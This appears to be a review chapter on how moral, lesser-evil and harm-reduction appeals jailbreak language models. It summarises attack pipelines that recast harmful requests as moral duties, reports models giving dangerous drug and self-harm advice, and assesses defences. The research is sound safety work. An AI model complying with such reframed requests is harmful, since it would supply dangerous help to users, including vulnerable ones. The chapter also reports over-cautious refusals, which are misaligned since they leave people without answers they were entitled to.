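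Even if the probes read harm correctly, the evidence is correlational. Chua and colleagues observed the signals while the models complied, which doesn't show that a weak refusal signal caused the compliance, or that the moral argument caused the weak signal. A signal that detects harm reliably can still be a poor way to control refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a different jailbreak on a small Qwen model. A monitor that read the model's harm representation caught every harmful prompt with no false alarms. At the best settings, adding the harm direction to the activations brought refusals of harmful requests back to between 71% and 83%, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

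The signals also do not show that ethical reasoning is what went wrong. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined which neurons respond to moral dilemmas in one of the same two models, and does not claim to have found a dedicated moral faculty. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, the descriptions of the most active neurons related to games, and for a scenario about a surgeon who alters memories, they were medical. The scores also combined activity from reading the prompt with activity from writing the answer, so a signal that looks moral could come from the model writing its justification rather than from the process that led to its choice.

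A stronger experiment would raise the refusal signal in both the dilemma conversations and conversations with the same number of turns but no dilemma, then compare how much compliance falls. If it fell equally in both, the weak signal would be a general feature of successful jailbreaks, since a model that complies presumably has a weak refusal signal whatever persuaded it. The weak signal could be attributed to the dilemma only if compliance fell by different amounts.

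## Harmful requests recast as a moral duty

A user who makes a lesser-evil appeal admits that the requested act does some harm. A user can also deny any wrong and present the act as a duty, as when a man who has read his sister's diary says he was protecting the family. Khorramrouz and colleagues tested whether claims of this kind get language models to comply with harmful requests. They were inspired by historical cases such as Nazi propaganda, which presented the persecution of Jewish people as a way to protect the nation.

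### Six moral foundations

The study sorts moral reasons using Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 and later developed with Jesse Graham and others. According to the theory, moral judgements grow out of a few innate concerns, which each culture shapes in its own way. The theory describes what people treat as moral and takes no position on whether they are right. It now has six foundations:

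- care, or sensitivity to the suffering of others
- fairness, which covers justice, rights and returning what one has received
- loyalty to one's own group
- authority, meaning respect for hierarchy and tradition
- sanctity, a concern with purity and contamination
- liberty, or resistance to being dominated.

Liberty was a later addition to the theory. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) surveyed 11,994 self-described libertarians, who endorsed individual liberty more strongly than liberals and conservatives did, and every other moral principle more weakly. The theory's standard questionnaire still covers only the first five foundations.

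Harm-reduction and lesser-evil appeals belong mainly under care, because in both the user asks the model to act so that people suffer less. The theory therefore places harm prevention alongside five other kinds of moral reason, unlike Zeng and colleagues' list of forty persuasion techniques. Psychologists dispute whether the foundations explain people's politics, but this experiment uses them only as a list.

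### One run and five runs

Khorramrouz and colleagues collected 219 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They tested five models released between December 2024 and August 2025: GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok-3, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Microsoft's small model Phi-4.

For each request, an automated system identified the foundation that the request violated, rated how plausibly each of the six foundations could justify the request, and restated it as serving one of them. The target model answered the restated request. Separately, the system wrote an account of past cases in which people defended similar acts on moral grounds. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote the final answer from the original request, the target's reply and the historical account. The target seems to have carried out every step except the last.

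The plain requests never succeeded on four of the models and succeeded 10% of the time on Grok-3. One run of the full system succeeded on 66% of the 50 AdvBench requests with GPT-4.1, 90% with Llama 4 and 96% with DeepSeek-V3.1. The rates were lower on the other two benchmarks, JailbreakBench (63% for GPT-4.1 and 87% for Llama 4) and HarmBench (58% for GPT-4.1 and 74% for Llama 4). Over five runs on AdvBench, 92% of requests succeeded at least once with GPT-4.1, 98% with Phi-4 and 100% with the other three models.

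Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Khorramrouz and colleagues report a plain-request baseline, which is low enough to rule out repetition as the main explanation. Even if the true success rate were 5% per attempt where they measured zero, five plain attempts would succeed on at most 23% of requests. But the baseline differs from the full system in much more than the moral reason, because the target receives only the plain request.

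### The second model's share of the answer

The headline rates measure only how often the whole system produced a final text that the judges did not classify as a refusal. They don't measure the target model's compliance, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote every answer that counted.

Khorramrouz and colleagues assessed what the target had contributed by scoring the intermediate material from AdvBench for adequacy, or how fully it satisfied the original request. A score of 1 or 2 means a refusal or irrelevant reply, 3 to 6 a partial answer, and 7 to 10 a complete one.

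| Target model | Reply to the restated request | Historical account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Grok-3 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Phi-4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Only one of the ten averages reaches 7. Llama 4 gave partial answers on average, although 90% of its requests succeeded. Phi-4's replies scored barely above a refusal, yet 31 of its 50 requests succeeded in all five runs.

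One reason for the low scores is that restating a request can change what it asks for. In one pair in the appendix to Zeng and colleagues' paper, the original request is for writing that promotes cruelty to animals and the restated one is for writing against it, so a model does nothing wrong by granting the second.

Khorramrouz and colleagues think that DeepSeek-R1 raised the scores by realigning the material with the original request. It may also have supplied missing content from its own knowledge. They ran the system with only the restated request, with only the historical account and with both. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the target, the historical account alone led to more successes than the restated request alone, even though the account had scored 2.9 for adequacy and the reply to the restated request had scored 7.1. The amount of harmful content the target had provided was therefore not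 the main factor in whether the final answer was a refusal. It did affect how complete the answer was to some extent, since the restated request raised the adequacy of the final answers more than the historical account did.

The researchers also traced the sentences of the final answers back to their sources. The success rate was 83% when the answer used something from the target's reply to the restated request and 31% when it used nothing from that reply. Judging by their percentages, about a tenth of the answers used nothing from it. They warn that these are only associations, and the causation could run the other way, because a final answer that refuses is unlikely to use the earlier reply.

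There is no control in which DeepSeek-R1 answers the plain request without help from the target. Other tests suggest it would comply with some requests, but their results vary widely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, reports an unsafe rate above 20% for the bare model and around 10% with a separate risk-control system switched on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports harmful responses to 58.8% of the misinformation requests in HarmBench, the model's worst category. Chua and colleagues got only 6% on StrongREJECT with a later version. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the same later version answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for a US reference model. DeepSeek-R1 might therefore account for a small part of the headline rates or for most of them.

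But it can't explain the differences between the targets, because it wrote the final answers for all of them. The 30-point gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on AdvBench is about four times its standard error, so something in GPT-4.1's material made the final answers fail more often. GPT-4.1 may have refused more of the restated requests. It may also have restated them less skilfully, since it seems to have written them itself, and that would make it look safer than it is. Having one fixed model write the restated requests for every target, and scoring each target's own replies for refusal, would separate the two explanations.

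### How far to trust the judges

Two of three researchers rated each of the 250 final AdvBench answers without knowing which target it came from. They agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal, with a kappa of 0.948. Their adequacy ratings had a rank correlation of 0.754, where 1 means the raters ranked the answers in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

The researchers then tried the five target models as judges and compared them with the human ratings.

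| Judge | Refusal (kappa) | Adequacy (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0.918 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.888 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.873 | 0.370 |
| Llama 4 | 0.859 | 0.459 |
| Phi-4 | 0.456 | −0.082 |

A majority vote of Grok-3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 determined refusals, while GPT-4.1 alone scored adequacy. The refusal judgements on AdvBench are therefore reliable, but the adequacy scores are much rougher. The difference between Phi-4's 2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1's 7.1 is probably real, but a difference between 4.2 and 4.5 is not meaningful.

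Choosing the judges and measuring their agreement on the same 250 answers slightly inflates the agreement scores of the judges chosen. Nobody checked the answers from the other two benchmarks by hand. All three judges were also target models, and GPT-4.1 graded its own intermediate material, giving it 1.8, the lowest score in the table.

The headline success rate would overstate harm even if the refusal judge made no mistakes. Under the paper's stated criteria, an answer needs an adequacy score of at least 7 to count as a successful jailbreak, but the formula for the success rate counts every answer that isn't a refusal, so a vague or half-finished answer raises the rate as much as a complete one.

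### The same request on different runs

For each target, the table sorts the 50 AdvBench requests by how often they succeeded in five runs of the full system.

| Target model | Never | In some runs | In every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 29 | 17 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 18 | 31 |
| Grok-3 | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 16 | 34 |

GPT-4.1 had mixed results on 58% of the requests, the largest share. Khorramrouz and colleagues argue that this inconsistency substantially weakens its safety advantage. They are right when a user can keep trying, because the jailbreak success rate against GPT-4.1 was 30 points lower than against DeepSeek-V3.1 after one run but only 8 points lower after five.

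But mixed results are not a defect peculiar to GPT-4.1. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed result in five runs is

1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5.

If a model complies with probability p on each try, the chance that five independent tries give mixed results is 94% when p is 0.5 and 41% when p is 0.9. A model that complies nearly every time will therefore look more consistent than one that refuses half the time, so GPT-4.1's mixed results partly reflect its greater resistance.

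The requests also differed in difficulty. If every request to GPT-4.1 had the same 66% chance of succeeding, about six of the 50 would succeed in all five runs and practically none would fail in all five. In fact, 17 always succeeded and four always failed. Those four concerned explosives, illegal firearms, child sexual abuse material and driving someone to suicide. The only request that always failed with Phi-4 also concerned explosives. Chua and colleagues' dilemmas likewise failed on acts that almost everyone condemns.

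In each new run, the system reworded the request, the target and DeepSeek-R1 wrote new text, and the judges voted again, so the outcome could change at any of these steps. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured a smaller part of this variation by repeating harmful requests without rewording them. He sent 876 requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a response). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

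At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests changed label across five seeds. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent labelling by the judge.

In Khorramrouz and colleagues' study, the share of requests with mixed results ranged from 32% to 58%, although the judges had only two labels. The studies used different models and requests, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure the effect of the moral restatement, but their results are consistent. Larsen found that responses varied more on requests that models granted more often. In his set, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. If a model always refuses a plain request, its responses don't vary,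 but a restatement that makes the request look acceptable could make the outcome depend on chance.

Larsen also found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from all its samples 92.5% of the time. An average over many requests can still be reliable despite errors of that size, but a claim that a model refuses a particular request should be based on several responses.

### Which foundations the system chose

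The system labeled most of the 219 requests as violating care, with fairness close behind. To justify a request, it chose liberty or authority as the foundation about 70% of the time. It occasionally chose the same foundation that the request violated.

The five models also completed the theory's standard 32-item questionnaire six times each. On its scale of 0 to 5, they averaged 4.2 to 4.8 on fairness and 3.6 to 4.6 on care, but only 1.8 to 3.4 on loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern using 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those people, most models gave more weight to care and fairness and less to the other three.

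Khorramrouz and colleagues suggest that these results are linked because models may detect harm better when it violates a foundation they emphasise, so a justification based on a neglected foundation may get past them more easily. The opposite prediction is just as reasonable, since a model that gives authority little weight should be hard to sway with an appeal to authority. Wang and Koch's finding that models barely move towards distant moral positions fits the second prediction better. The questionnaire doesn't measure liberty, so it can't show which prediction holds for that foundation.

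The 70% figure can't settle it either, because it reflects what the system selected, not what worked best. The system chose a foundation by rating how plausible each justification was, before the target saw the restated request. It didn't try the same request under the other foundations, and the paper gives no success rates by foundation.

The selection process also disfavored appeals to harm prevention. The system looked for a foundation other than the one a request violated, and most requests violated care. Appeals to preventing harm would therefore have been uncommon however well they worked. The study provides no evidence that they work better or worse than appeals to liberty or authority.

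The labels are uncertain. The models that assigned them ranked care and fairness highest in the questionnaire, so they may have detected those violations more readily than others. Many requests also violate several foundations at once. Khorramrouz and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that human labels would help.

The success rates in the existing runs aren't enough to rank the foundations. If the system mostly chose authority for requests about hacking, for example, and those requests were easy to jailbreak, authority would look effective. A proper test would restate every request under each of the six foundations and in a neutral version, keep its substance the same, and score the target's own replies. That would take 1,533 prompts per model (219 requests × 7 versions).

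### Comparisons with earlier attacks

Khorramrouz and colleagues write that their system outperforms or matches earlier methods. Their table lists its success rates after three runs, 98% on Llama 4 and 86% on GPT-4.1, alongside Zeng and colleagues' 68% on Llama 2 and 86% on GPT-3.5. But in their limitations section, they describe the figures as "context rather than a controlled comparison of effectiveness".

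Khorramrouz and colleagues note that the earlier studies tested other models, used other judges and allowed different numbers of attempts. One trial of Zeng and colleagues' method could use all 40 techniques, while one run of the newer system makes a single pass. Khorramrouz and colleagues also estimated some of the older rates from a chart. The figures for DeepInception, a method that places a request inside layers of fiction, are average harmfulness scores, not success rates. The limitations section mentions Zeng and colleagues' 88% on GPT-4, but the table omits this figure, which is higher than the newer system's 86% on GPT-4.1.

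Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it validly. They compare the mistake to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. The comparison with Zeng and colleagues fails both conditions, and the errors favour different methods. The older method benefited from more attempts, while the newer one benefited from counting every non-refusal as a success, not just answers with the top mark, and from using a second model to write the answers. Finding out which effect is larger would require rerunning both methods under the same conditions.

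Changing the settings can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with a method that repeatedly rephrases the request, using Vicuna, a small open model. Under the original settings, the rephrasing method led by 32 points. When they allowed both methods five responses per request and cut the rephrasing method from five parallel searches to one, the rephrasing method fell 50 points behind.

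## Drug and self-harm requests made in the name of safety

The harm-reduction appeal comes most naturally in requests about drug use. Someone who will take a pill at a festival regardless of advice may be safer if he knows what it does, but he may also be using the argument as an excuse. Questions about drugs and self-harm should therefore be a good way to measure how much the appeal changes a model's responses.

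No published experiment appears to compare refusals of prompts that differ only in whether the user claims they will go ahead regardless, or only in whether they claim the information is available elsewhere. The social-proof test by Cialdini's group comes closest, but the remark about university courses appeared in both of its prompts. Researchers have instead varied the user's stated purpose or what the user admits about themselves, and have tested chatbots with scripted at-risk users.

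### When an answer is the right one

Answering a question about drugs is not in itself a failure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes safety training based on the model's answer as well as the request. Its grading instructions classify the user's intent as definitely benign, definitely malicious, or unclear. The unclear category covers requests that look innocent but have a harmful use. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for a reply that only teaches the user something about safety, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer. The severity of any harm is graded separately. Anthropic gives Claude heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. On these descriptions, neither company decides whether to answer a question by its topic alone.

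For self-harm, *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with the person. According to the paper, people who mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot are usually expressing distress, not asking for harmful help. Suicide-prevention practice emphasises staying in contact and planning for safety together. A model should therefore withhold dangerous details but keep talking, although a judge that sorts replies into refusals and compliance could score such a reply either way.

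Suppose the festival-goer asks which symptoms mean that a friend needs an ambulance. The model should answer whether or not his story is true, so the appeal makes no difference. If he asks how to make the drug, the model should refuse even if his story is true, because he could take the pill without knowing how to make it. Questions about amounts are hard because an accurate answer might prevent an overdose, but the same question could come from someone who wants to cause one.

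### Experiments that vary the user's purpose

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers took 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone, and tested each with a benign purpose, a harmful purpose and no stated purpose. The model refused 15 requests with no stated purpose, 8 with a benign one and 17 with a harmful one. The test was very small and used a keyword check to identify refusals, but the model's responses changed in the right direction, since someone who owns a locked phone has a good reason to get help with it.

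A stated purpose can also make a model comply when it shouldn't. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested a small medical model on 250 requests and collected 4,500 responses. The model complied 29.0% of the time with the baseline prompt. Claiming an educational purpose raised this by 24.0 percentage points, and claiming a clinical purpose raised it by 14.7. Repeating the request added 8.3 points. Two kinds of blunt pressure added 3.6 and 3.1 points, which could be chance.

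The educational claim clearly did better than repetition. The clinical claim may not have, because its gain could plausibly be as low as 8.4 points. This comparison is more favourable to giving reasons than the one in DuET-PD, but it covers only one model. The kind of safety rule tested also affected compliance far more than the framing did.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of queries. One set had 45 queries that seem harmless until the user reveals a bad motive, and the other had 440 that look harmful until the context explains them. The models received each query with no motive, a benign one or a malicious one. With the harmless-looking queries, models often complied when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. They refused the harmful-looking queries more often to begin with, but still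 adjusted the kind of refusal to the motive. GPT-4o generated the first set of queries, classified all the responses and was one of the nine models tested, so its own tendencies may have shaped the results.

In the same paper, 480 people rated replies to such queries and liked direct refusals least. Compared with full compliance, replies that gave general information without usable details lowered positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusals did, but models seldom replied this way. This approach suits drug questions poorly, because the detail that makes an answer risky may also be the one that would make the user safer.

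None of these purposes is a harm-reduction appeal, because a user who mentions an exam or his own phone implies that nobody will get hurt. The festival-goer admits that somebody might get hurt and gives that risk as the reason to help him. A model could treat the admission as a reason to answer or as a warning sign.

### Admitting a risk

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested how three small open models respond to users who reveal a risk. They built 11,712 prompts about food, each joining a context to a request. In a risky context, the user disclosed an eating disorder, asked on behalf of a friend, or made a misleading claim, such as having professional authority or a specialist's approval. A risky request asked for something like a severely restrictive meal plan, while a neutral one might ask whether the user could eat an ordinary food. The table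 gives the share of full refusals.

| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0.0% | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Risky | Neutral | 45.9% | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Risky | Risky | 69.5% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

The models reacted much more to the context than to the request. Gemma refused 94.4% of ordinary questions that came with a risky context, but only 1.9% of risky requests without one. A clinician who specialises in eating disorders reviewed 268 of the responses. For each model, the clinician judged 15 of 21 responses to risky requests with a neutral context to be unsafe.

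If these models treated drug questions the same way, a user who said he would take the drug anyway might get fewer answers than one who said nothing about himself. The table isn't a direct test of this, because its risky contexts combine honest admissions with misleading claims, and the two can have opposite effects. For example, a false claim of professional authority substantially increased Qwen's compliance, while Gemma kept refusing.

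The Qwen column also needs caution. At the rates in the table, about 26 of the 45 Qwen replies from risky contexts that the clinician saw should have been full refusals, but none were. The researchers classified refusals with keyword rules, which may have counted warnings as refusals. The sample the clinician saw may also have been unrepresentative, though it would have to be very unusual to contain no refusals. Gemma's results agree better with the clinician's sample.

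Pucci and colleagues treat refusal as the right outcome for most of the risky prompts, and the clinician among them rated every full refusal as safe. But the clinicians they consulted cautioned that a good reply must balance empathy and safety. Someone in recovery who asks whether she can eat butter is asking for permission to eat, and a flat refusal may not be what she needs.

### Requests taken from court cases

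Drug requests also appear in EVIL, a benchmark built from Chinese and American court judgments and introduced in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Its 5,747 instructions cover 269 types of offence, and each combines a first-person scenario based on a real case with a query that reflects one of 50 illicit intents. Another language model applied a list of rules to classify responses, which counted as safe if they gave no help with the illicit request.

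On average across the models, fewer than 60% of responses to instructions about drug offences were safe in both countries. Models did better on violent crimes and on crimes that carry long sentences. GPT-4o gave safe responses to about 57% of all instructions in each country. The instructions describe a situation and what the user wants, without a separate argument to persuade the model. Models therefore comply with more than 40% of these drug requests before any appeal is added, compared with almost none of the requests about explosives.

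Two results on intent look relevant to moral appeals but need careful reading. Models helped more often when the user wanted a deceptive justification for something illegal than when the user wanted help to carry it out. The safety rate differed by 14 to 21 points for OpenAI's o3-mini on American cases, and by 1 to 8 points for GPT-4o on the same cases. Models also tended to help more when the request concerned the user's motives or state of mind than when it concerned outward actions. In the first comparison, the user wants the model to produce the justification, perhaps to mislead a court, whereas in a lesser-evil appeal the user gives the justification to the model. Because the request changes along with the intent, the gap doesn't measure uplift from a framing.

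The benchmark's results on identity matter more for designing a test of the harm-reduction appeal. On Chinese cases, GPT-4o's safety rate was 4 to 7 points lower for elderly users than for young adults. On American cases, it was 3 to 7 points lower for non-White users than for White users, and o3-mini had a similar gap of 2 to 5 points. Differences between men and women could be due to chance. People who make harm-reduction appeals usually identify themselves, for example as a worried parent or an outreach worker. If the control prompt leaves out that identity, a gain of a few points might come from the identity rather than the argument.

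A model can also have a high safety rate and still give poor replies. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rates of any model, at 83% on Chinese cases and 85% on American ones, but only about 1% of its responses included a responsible warning or guidance. Most of the others were one-line refusals, which would be little use to someone about to take a drug.

### Whether the answers make drug use safer

The premise of a harm-reduction appeal is that the answer will lower the danger, so the answer's accuracy matters as much as the model's willingness to give it. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions of the kind that people who use drugs ask. There were 1,638 yes-or-no questions about whether something is safe, 372 that required a number, such as an amount or a duration, and 150 about how risky it is to combine two substances. The reference answers came from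 four harm-reduction sources.

Ten of the 11 models gave a usable answer to at least 95% of the questions. The exception, Gemma 3 27B, returned mostly empty replies when asked for a number. The researchers instructed every model to answer and ran no version without that instruction, so the high rates are not evidence that a harm-reduction framing works. The models might also have answered many of the questions anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered all but one of the 2,160 questions, which leaves almost no room for any appeal to raise compliance.

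Accuracy was lower. Ten models agreed with the sources on 82% to 89% of the yes-or-no questions, and the eleventh, which answered no to most of them, agreed on 59%. Most mistakes were over-cautious. Each of the ten was right at least 94% of the time when it answered yes, but answered no to 19% to 36% of the questions whose correct answer was yes. These errors are unlikely to poison users, but might drive them to a worse source.

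The numerical answers were more worrying, with accuracy often below 60% even when the researchers allowed a margin of error. Models tended to overstate the risk of drug combinations, but o4-mini rated one combination two levels safer than the sources, which call it dangerous. Giving models the relevant passages from the sources removed the severe underestimates but increased the number of mild ones. It also raised the best yes-or-no accuracy to about 95%, but made some models answer less often. Qwen3 32B's response rate fell from 96% to 59%.

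The reference answers also have weaknesses. GPT-4o mini extracted the questions and answers for the first two types from the sources, and was then one of the models tested. Still, errors of this size are a reason not to supply amounts in response to a harm-reduction appeal, however sincere the user is. A model that explains the danger signs and withholds a number it would often get wrong may reduce harm more than one that complies in full.

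### Chatbots tested with scripted users

Schoene and Canca (2025) ran two scripted conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide, on six chatbots in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*. The user first said she intended to hurt herself, and later claimed an academic interest in the subject. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot's safeguards held.

| Chatbot | Self-harm | Suicide |
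|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, paid | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT-4o, free | Held | Held |
| Perplexity | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi | Held | Held |

Safeguards failed on four of the six chatbots for self-harm and on two for suicide, but some failures were more serious than others. According to the written descriptions, Claude never named tools or methods and gave only general academic information, and Gemini declined to give the detailed list the user requested. The paid ChatGPT and Perplexity clearly failed on any definition, because they gave detailed and dangerous answers in the suicide conversation, and a practising doctor confirmed that the information could lead to lethal harm. The user had declared her intention a few messages earlier and never took it back, so the conversation contained good evidence against the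 purpose she later claimed.

The study shows less about how much the claimed academic purpose mattered, because it has no matching conversation in which the user keeps asking without mentioning academic work. Perplexity also began giving general information about self-harm before the user brought that up. Schoene and Canca adapted some prompts to particular chatbots and stopped when a chatbot refused consistently. The table records one outcome for each chatbot and script. A chatbot that failed in 30% of conversations would pass a single run 70% of the time, so the difference between the paid and free versions of ChatGPT could be due to chance. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic about the results before publishing, and all four acknowledged receipt.

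The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a larger test of ChatGPT in 2025. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. Each persona had 20 prompts. The group then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API, producing 1,200 responses (*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*). It classed 638 of them (53%) as harmful, with the highest rate, 66%, for eating disorders, according to the summary in Altiorem's *Fake friend*.

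Journalists from the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that they found ChatGPT typically warned the user against the risky activity and then supplied a detailed, personalised plan. A judge that treated a warning as a sign of a safe answer would miss these harmful plans. OpenAI replied, according to Global News, that it was still refining how the chatbot identifies and responds to sensitive situations.

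ChatGPT gave harmful answers 53% of the time, by the group's own classification, when the group ran 60 prompts 20 times each. The group chose those prompts to probe severe dangers to teenagers, so the figure is not the share of teenagers' questions that get a harmful answer. It also pools prompts with different content, so it doesn't measure how much any reason a user might offer raises the rate of harmful answers.

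### An overdose and a lawsuit

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking several substances. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026 (IBTimes UK, *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*). They allege that ChatGPT advised him to take a drug combination without warning him of the risk, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. The reports describe no court ruling on these claims. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that the product is not a substitute for medical care (Boing Boing, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student*, 2026).

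It is unclear whether the California teenager's case was a jailbreak. OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) describes a system that refused at first and gave dangerous advice after the user manipulated it. But this is a short classification note in an AI incident monitor, based on press coverage, so it is weak evidence about what changed the model's replies. Virdi's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* describes 18 months of questions about drug safety. If the teenager was sincerely asking how to stay safe and got wrong answers, he did not jailbreak anything, and his case would be closer to the errors in HRIPBench. Harm-reduction specialists interviewed in Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* similarly worry that an answer can sound compassionate and well informed and still contain a critical mistake.

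Even a complete transcript couldn't show how often a harm-reduction appeal works. If the parents' account is right, the case shows that ChatGPT could give dangerous advice over a long series of conversations. To get a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many people made similar requests, how many the model refused, and what happened when people asked without the appeal. Reporters hear about deaths, but seldom about users who got a refusal or whom good advice kept out of hospital. A single case can also lead to several news reports, and the AI Incident Database lists three about this death.

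Over long use, a model is likely to give a bad answer even if the user never tries to persuade it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one drug question in 200, at random. A user who asked 300 such questions over 18 months would have a 78% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.995^300). An investigator who later read the conversation might wrongly conclude that whatever reason the user happened to give just before that reply had caused it.

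Researchers can combine test results with estimates of how many people use each chatbot, but the result is still not a rate of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this for American teenagers' mental-health questions, with the formula

B = E × mean(σ × g),

where E is the estimated exposure to a type of scenario, σ is the severity of each scenario and g is how far the model's reply falls short of a competent one. For scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated burden B was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. Two chatbots that reply equally well will differ by a factor of ten on this measure if one has ten times the exposure, so the ratio can't be read as a comparison of their safety. The paper itself states that B doesn't estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed.

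## Defences against moral and persuasive framing

A developer can defend a model against persuasion by changing the user's message before the model reads it, checking messages with a separate program, or training the model differently. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024. A defence can fail by letting harmful answers through or by making the model refuse harmless requests, and several of the experiments measured only the harmful answers.

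### Changing the message

Many early defences looked for signs that a machine had produced the prompt. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as gibberish. Zeng and colleagues did not test such filters because their persuasive prompts read like ordinary writing. They tested seven other published defences on the prompts from their 400-attempt experiment.

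Four of the seven defences make random changes to the prompt, such as dropping or swapping parts of it, and check how the response changes. They lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 18 points on any model. Changing a few characters can stop a tuned string of gibberish from working, but an argument with typing errors still makes sense. A fifth defence, which has a model judge whether a response is harmful, lowered GPT-4's ASR by only 4 points.

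Rewriting the whole prompt worked better. The table gives the ASR for the two defences that do this and for three that Zeng and colleagues designed. The last column is GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of general tasks such as writing and maths.

| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrasing the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
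| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Telling the model to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Rephrasing cut the ASR on GPT-4 only from 92% to 60%, probably because a paraphrase keeps the reasons the user gave. But the ASR understates the benefit to a developer whose users seldom try 400 times. If the 400 attempts were independent, as in the earlier calculation, the success rate per prompt would have fallen by almost two-thirds, from about 0.6% to 0.2%.

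The system-prompt instruction to resist persuasion had the least overhead of the new defences, lowering GPT-4's MT-bench score by only 0.12 points. It worked well on GPT-3.5, but attacks on GPT-4 still succeeded 38% of the time.

The summarising defences use a second model to reduce the message to its core question, and the target model sees only that question. In one version, GPT-4 wrote the summaries. In the other, GPT-3.5 wrote them after Zeng and colleagues trained it on 100 examples. Half were persuasive prompts, each paired with the plain request behind it, and half were ordinary instructions. The GPT-3.5 version reduced the ASR to 2–4%.

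Summarising the prompt removes the persuasive framing, so this defence relies on the target model to refuse the plain request. It would do little for the drug requests from court cases, which models often granted without any argument. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers. The MT-bench score fell by more than two points on GPT-4 and both Claude models, perhaps because a summary drops details that a task depends on.

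The trained summariser also had an advantage over a real defender. Its 50 persuasive examples came from the same 230 prompts that Zeng and colleagues had used to train the attacker, so it had been trained on this same attack. It did generalise to some other attacks, as the hand-written role plays that had jailbroken Claude 2 in about one attempt in ten never succeeded with the summariser in place.

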